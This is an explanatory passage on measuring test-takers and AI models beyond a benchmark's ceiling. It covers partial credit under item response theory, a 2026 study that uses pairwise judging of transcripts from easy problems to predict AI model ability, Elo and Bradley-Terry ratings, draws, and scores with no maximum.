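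Suppose a programming task awards one point for a program that works on ordinary inputs, a second for handling rare inputs and a third for handling inputs designed to break it. The three points have difficulties of 0, 3 and 6 logits, and a is 1. A has an ability of 6 logits and B has an ability of 8. Both earn the first point more than 99.7% of the time, but A earns all three points 50% of the time and B does so 88% of the time, so the third point separates them well.

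Partial credit raises the ceiling only if the extra points are harder to earn than the original one. If the tester instead gives full marks for a working program and half marks for a nearly working one, A and B both still get full marks. This kind of partial credit helps tell weak test-takers apart on a hard test.

### Judging how a model solved an easy problem

Two correct answers may come from solutions of very different quality. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutions, tests whether the full transcripts of AI models' solutions to easy problems can predict how well the models do on hard ones.

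The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They predicted the abilities of 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. For each group, they used seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers used the remaining items only to measure each model's ability with IRT, and they compared each prediction with this true value. They did this separately for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

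The predictors received only correct solutions to saturated items, up to 100 items in each domain. The baseline ignored the transcripts and gave every target the average ability of the reference models. One method used simple features, such as transcript length and how often the model expressed doubt. Another used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its content. In absolute scoring, a language model rated each transcript from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, a language model compared two correct solutions to the same problem and judged which came from the more capable model.

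The table shows the average squared errors, on the IRT ability scale:

| Domain | Baseline | Simple features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

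Pairwise judging had a typical error of about 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. This advantage was statistically significant overall, but coding and cybersecurity were the only individual domains where it was significant. The error also didn't grow for targets further above the best reference model, which is encouraging for measurement above a ceiling.

To turn the judge's choices into an ability estimate, the researchers first measured how strongly its preferences depend on known differences in ability between reference models. Suppose each unit of ability adds 1.5 to the log odds that the judge prefers a model. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model of ability 1 in 80 of 100 comparisons, the log odds are ln(81/21), or 1.35, after adding 1 to each count to avoid infinite values. The new model's estimated ability is then 1 + 1.35/1.5, or 1.9. The researchers averaged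 many such estimates and pulled the result slightly towards the average of the reference models.

The baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. Using the abilities the study lists for each model, I calculate that adding the previous half-year's average gain to the baseline would have cut its squared error for early 2026 by about 88% in coding and 85% in cybersecurity. Pairwise judging cut it by 93% and 88%. Much of what the judge detected may therefore have been general progress, which a trend line can predict without transcripts. A judge might still be able to distinguish between two models released at the same time, which a trend line can't do.

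The definition of saturation was also fairly loose, since weaker models could fail some of the items. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was 118% of the baseline's in science, slightly worse than not reading the transcripts, but still only 19% in coding. Science solutions are often short, while a coding transcript records many decisions about what to try and which tools to use.

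Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The increase in mathematics, from 0.31 to 0.51, wasn't statistically significant. Developers often hide the reasoning of their best models, but pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six such models that the researchers tried on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

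One example suggests that the judge rewarded the presence of a derivation without properly checking it. Two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics. The weaker one, gpt-oss-20b, mostly recalled a standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever solution came first, but it missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2.

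### When the way of solving changes

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The judges and reference models came from late 2024 and didn't reason at length before answering. In mathematics, pairwise judging underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error of these estimates was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning lowered the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text can't account for all of the error.

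A likely explanation is that the new models' advantage showed mainly on hard problems. Checking its work and trying other approaches helps a model little on problems it would have solved anyway. Suppose a reasoning model is 3 units better than an older model on hard problems, but its solutions to easy ones look only as good as those of a model 1 unit better. A method calibrated on older models will then underestimate its advantage as 1 unit. More transcripts of easy problems won't correct this, because they all have the same bias.

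The method based on simple features did far worse. Its squared error in mathematics was 578, a typical error of 24 units on a scale where all the models were between about −5 and 2. One of its features was the length of the visible reasoning, which was far outside the range in the older models' transcripts.

By late 2025 the reference models included reasoning models, and the error of pairwise judging in mathematics fell to 0.27. Recalibration therefore helps, but only after testers have measured some of the new models on harder problems. Until then, they can't tell from saturated items alone whether the old calibration still applies.

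### Ratings from direct contests

Test-takers can also compete with each other, so that a strong opponent does the work of a hard item. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such contests in 1952. The probability that A beats B is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the one-parameter model with the opponent's ability in place of the item's difficulty. The Elo ratings used in chess follow the same curve in different units. If R is a player's rating, A's expected score is:

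E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, as on CAISI's scale for AI models, so one logit is about 174 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where K is a constant, S is the actual score and E is the expected score. With K = 10, a player rated 2700 who beats one rated 2800 had an expected score of 0.36 and gains 6.4 points.

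Chess ratings extend beyond the strongest human players. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, in 2014, is the highest official rating of any human, while lists of chess programs have put the strongest versions of Stockfish above 3600. At a gap of 720 points, the human would average about 1.6 points in 100 games, so a direct match would measure the gap poorly. Three intermediate programs can divide it into four steps of 180 points. At each step, the stronger side would average about 74% of the points, and both sides would win often enough to measure the difference.

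This uses the same principle as linking an easy test to a hard one and has the same weakness. The programs' ratings come mostly from games between programs, and the best human players now rarely play the best programs on equal terms, so the gaps between programs are much better established than the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen.

A rating predicts results within a group of players, but its zero point is arbitrary, as on the logit scale, so it doesn't show how close a player is to perfect play. A single rating also can't represent players with complementary strengths. If X beats Y 75% of the time, Y beats Z 75% of the time and Z beats X 75% of the time, all three get the same rating, and the model wrongly predicts an even chance in every game. A program's rating depends on the time limit and the computer it runs on.

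### Draws and unbeaten players

Draws become a serious problem among the strongest players. Suppose one program plays another 100 times, winning 10 games, losing 2 and drawing 88. Its score is 54%, a lead of only 28 Elo points. If we count only the 12 games with a winner, its odds are five to one, a lead of 280 points. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a draw as a separate outcome, would give the larger lead.

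Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a program that never loses will always draw with a perfect player, and no number of games from the normal starting position will show which is stronger. Organizers of computer tournaments therefore start games from positions that favor one side and have each program play both sides. A stronger program may win from the better side and draw from the worse one. This raises the ceiling, much as adding harder items to a test does.

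A player who has won every game has no finite rating under the Bradley-Terry model, for the same reason that a perfect score gives an infinite ability estimate. This can also happen to a group. If every program beats every human, the programs can be rated against each other and the humans against each other, but the estimated gap between the groups is infinite. Everyone's rating is finite only if, however the players are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A draw between the groups is enough if it counts as half a win for each side.

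Elo's updating formula always produces a number, which hides the problem. Suppose a player starts at 2000, with K = 10, and wins every game against opponents who stay at 2000. The player's rating will be about 2285 after 100 games and about 2695 after 1,000. It rises without limit, so it partly reflects how many games the player has played.

### Scores with no maximum

Many tasks produce an amount instead of a right or wrong answer, such as how quickly a program runs or how much a delivery route costs. If two programs both work, but one takes ten seconds and the other takes five, the faster one gets a better score. An even faster program would score higher still, without the tester having to write a new task.

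The best possible solution can still impose a ceiling. One example is the task of writing a program that sorts a list of 1,000 different items by comparing two at a time. There are 1000! possible orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so any method needs at least log₂(1000!) comparisons in the worst case, or 8,530 after rounding up. Merge sort, a standard textbook method, never needs more than 8,977. Even an unlimited intelligence could improve on that worst case by at most 5%, so we can't learn much from the task about anyone who already knows merge sort.

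For many other tasks nobody knows the best solution, but a tester can sometimes calculate a limit on how good it could be. Suppose a computer proves that no route between a set of towns is shorter than 980 kilometers, and A finds one of 1,000. A's route is at most about 2% longer than the best one. If the computer could only prove a limit of 500 kilometers, A's route might be the best or might be twice as long as necessary, and the tester would need a shorter route or a better proof to find out.

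Seconds and kilometers have a clear meaning, but they don't measure ability directly. Shortening a route from 1,100 kilometers to 1,050 may take a few minutes, while shortening it from 1,001 to 1,000 may take a new method. If the shortest possible route is 1,000 kilometers and test-taker A finds one of 1,005 and test-taker B one of 1,001, B's route is less than half a percent shorter than A's, but it exceeds the minimum by four fifths less. To find out how much more ability B's route took, a tester has to see which other test-takers can match it, and how often.
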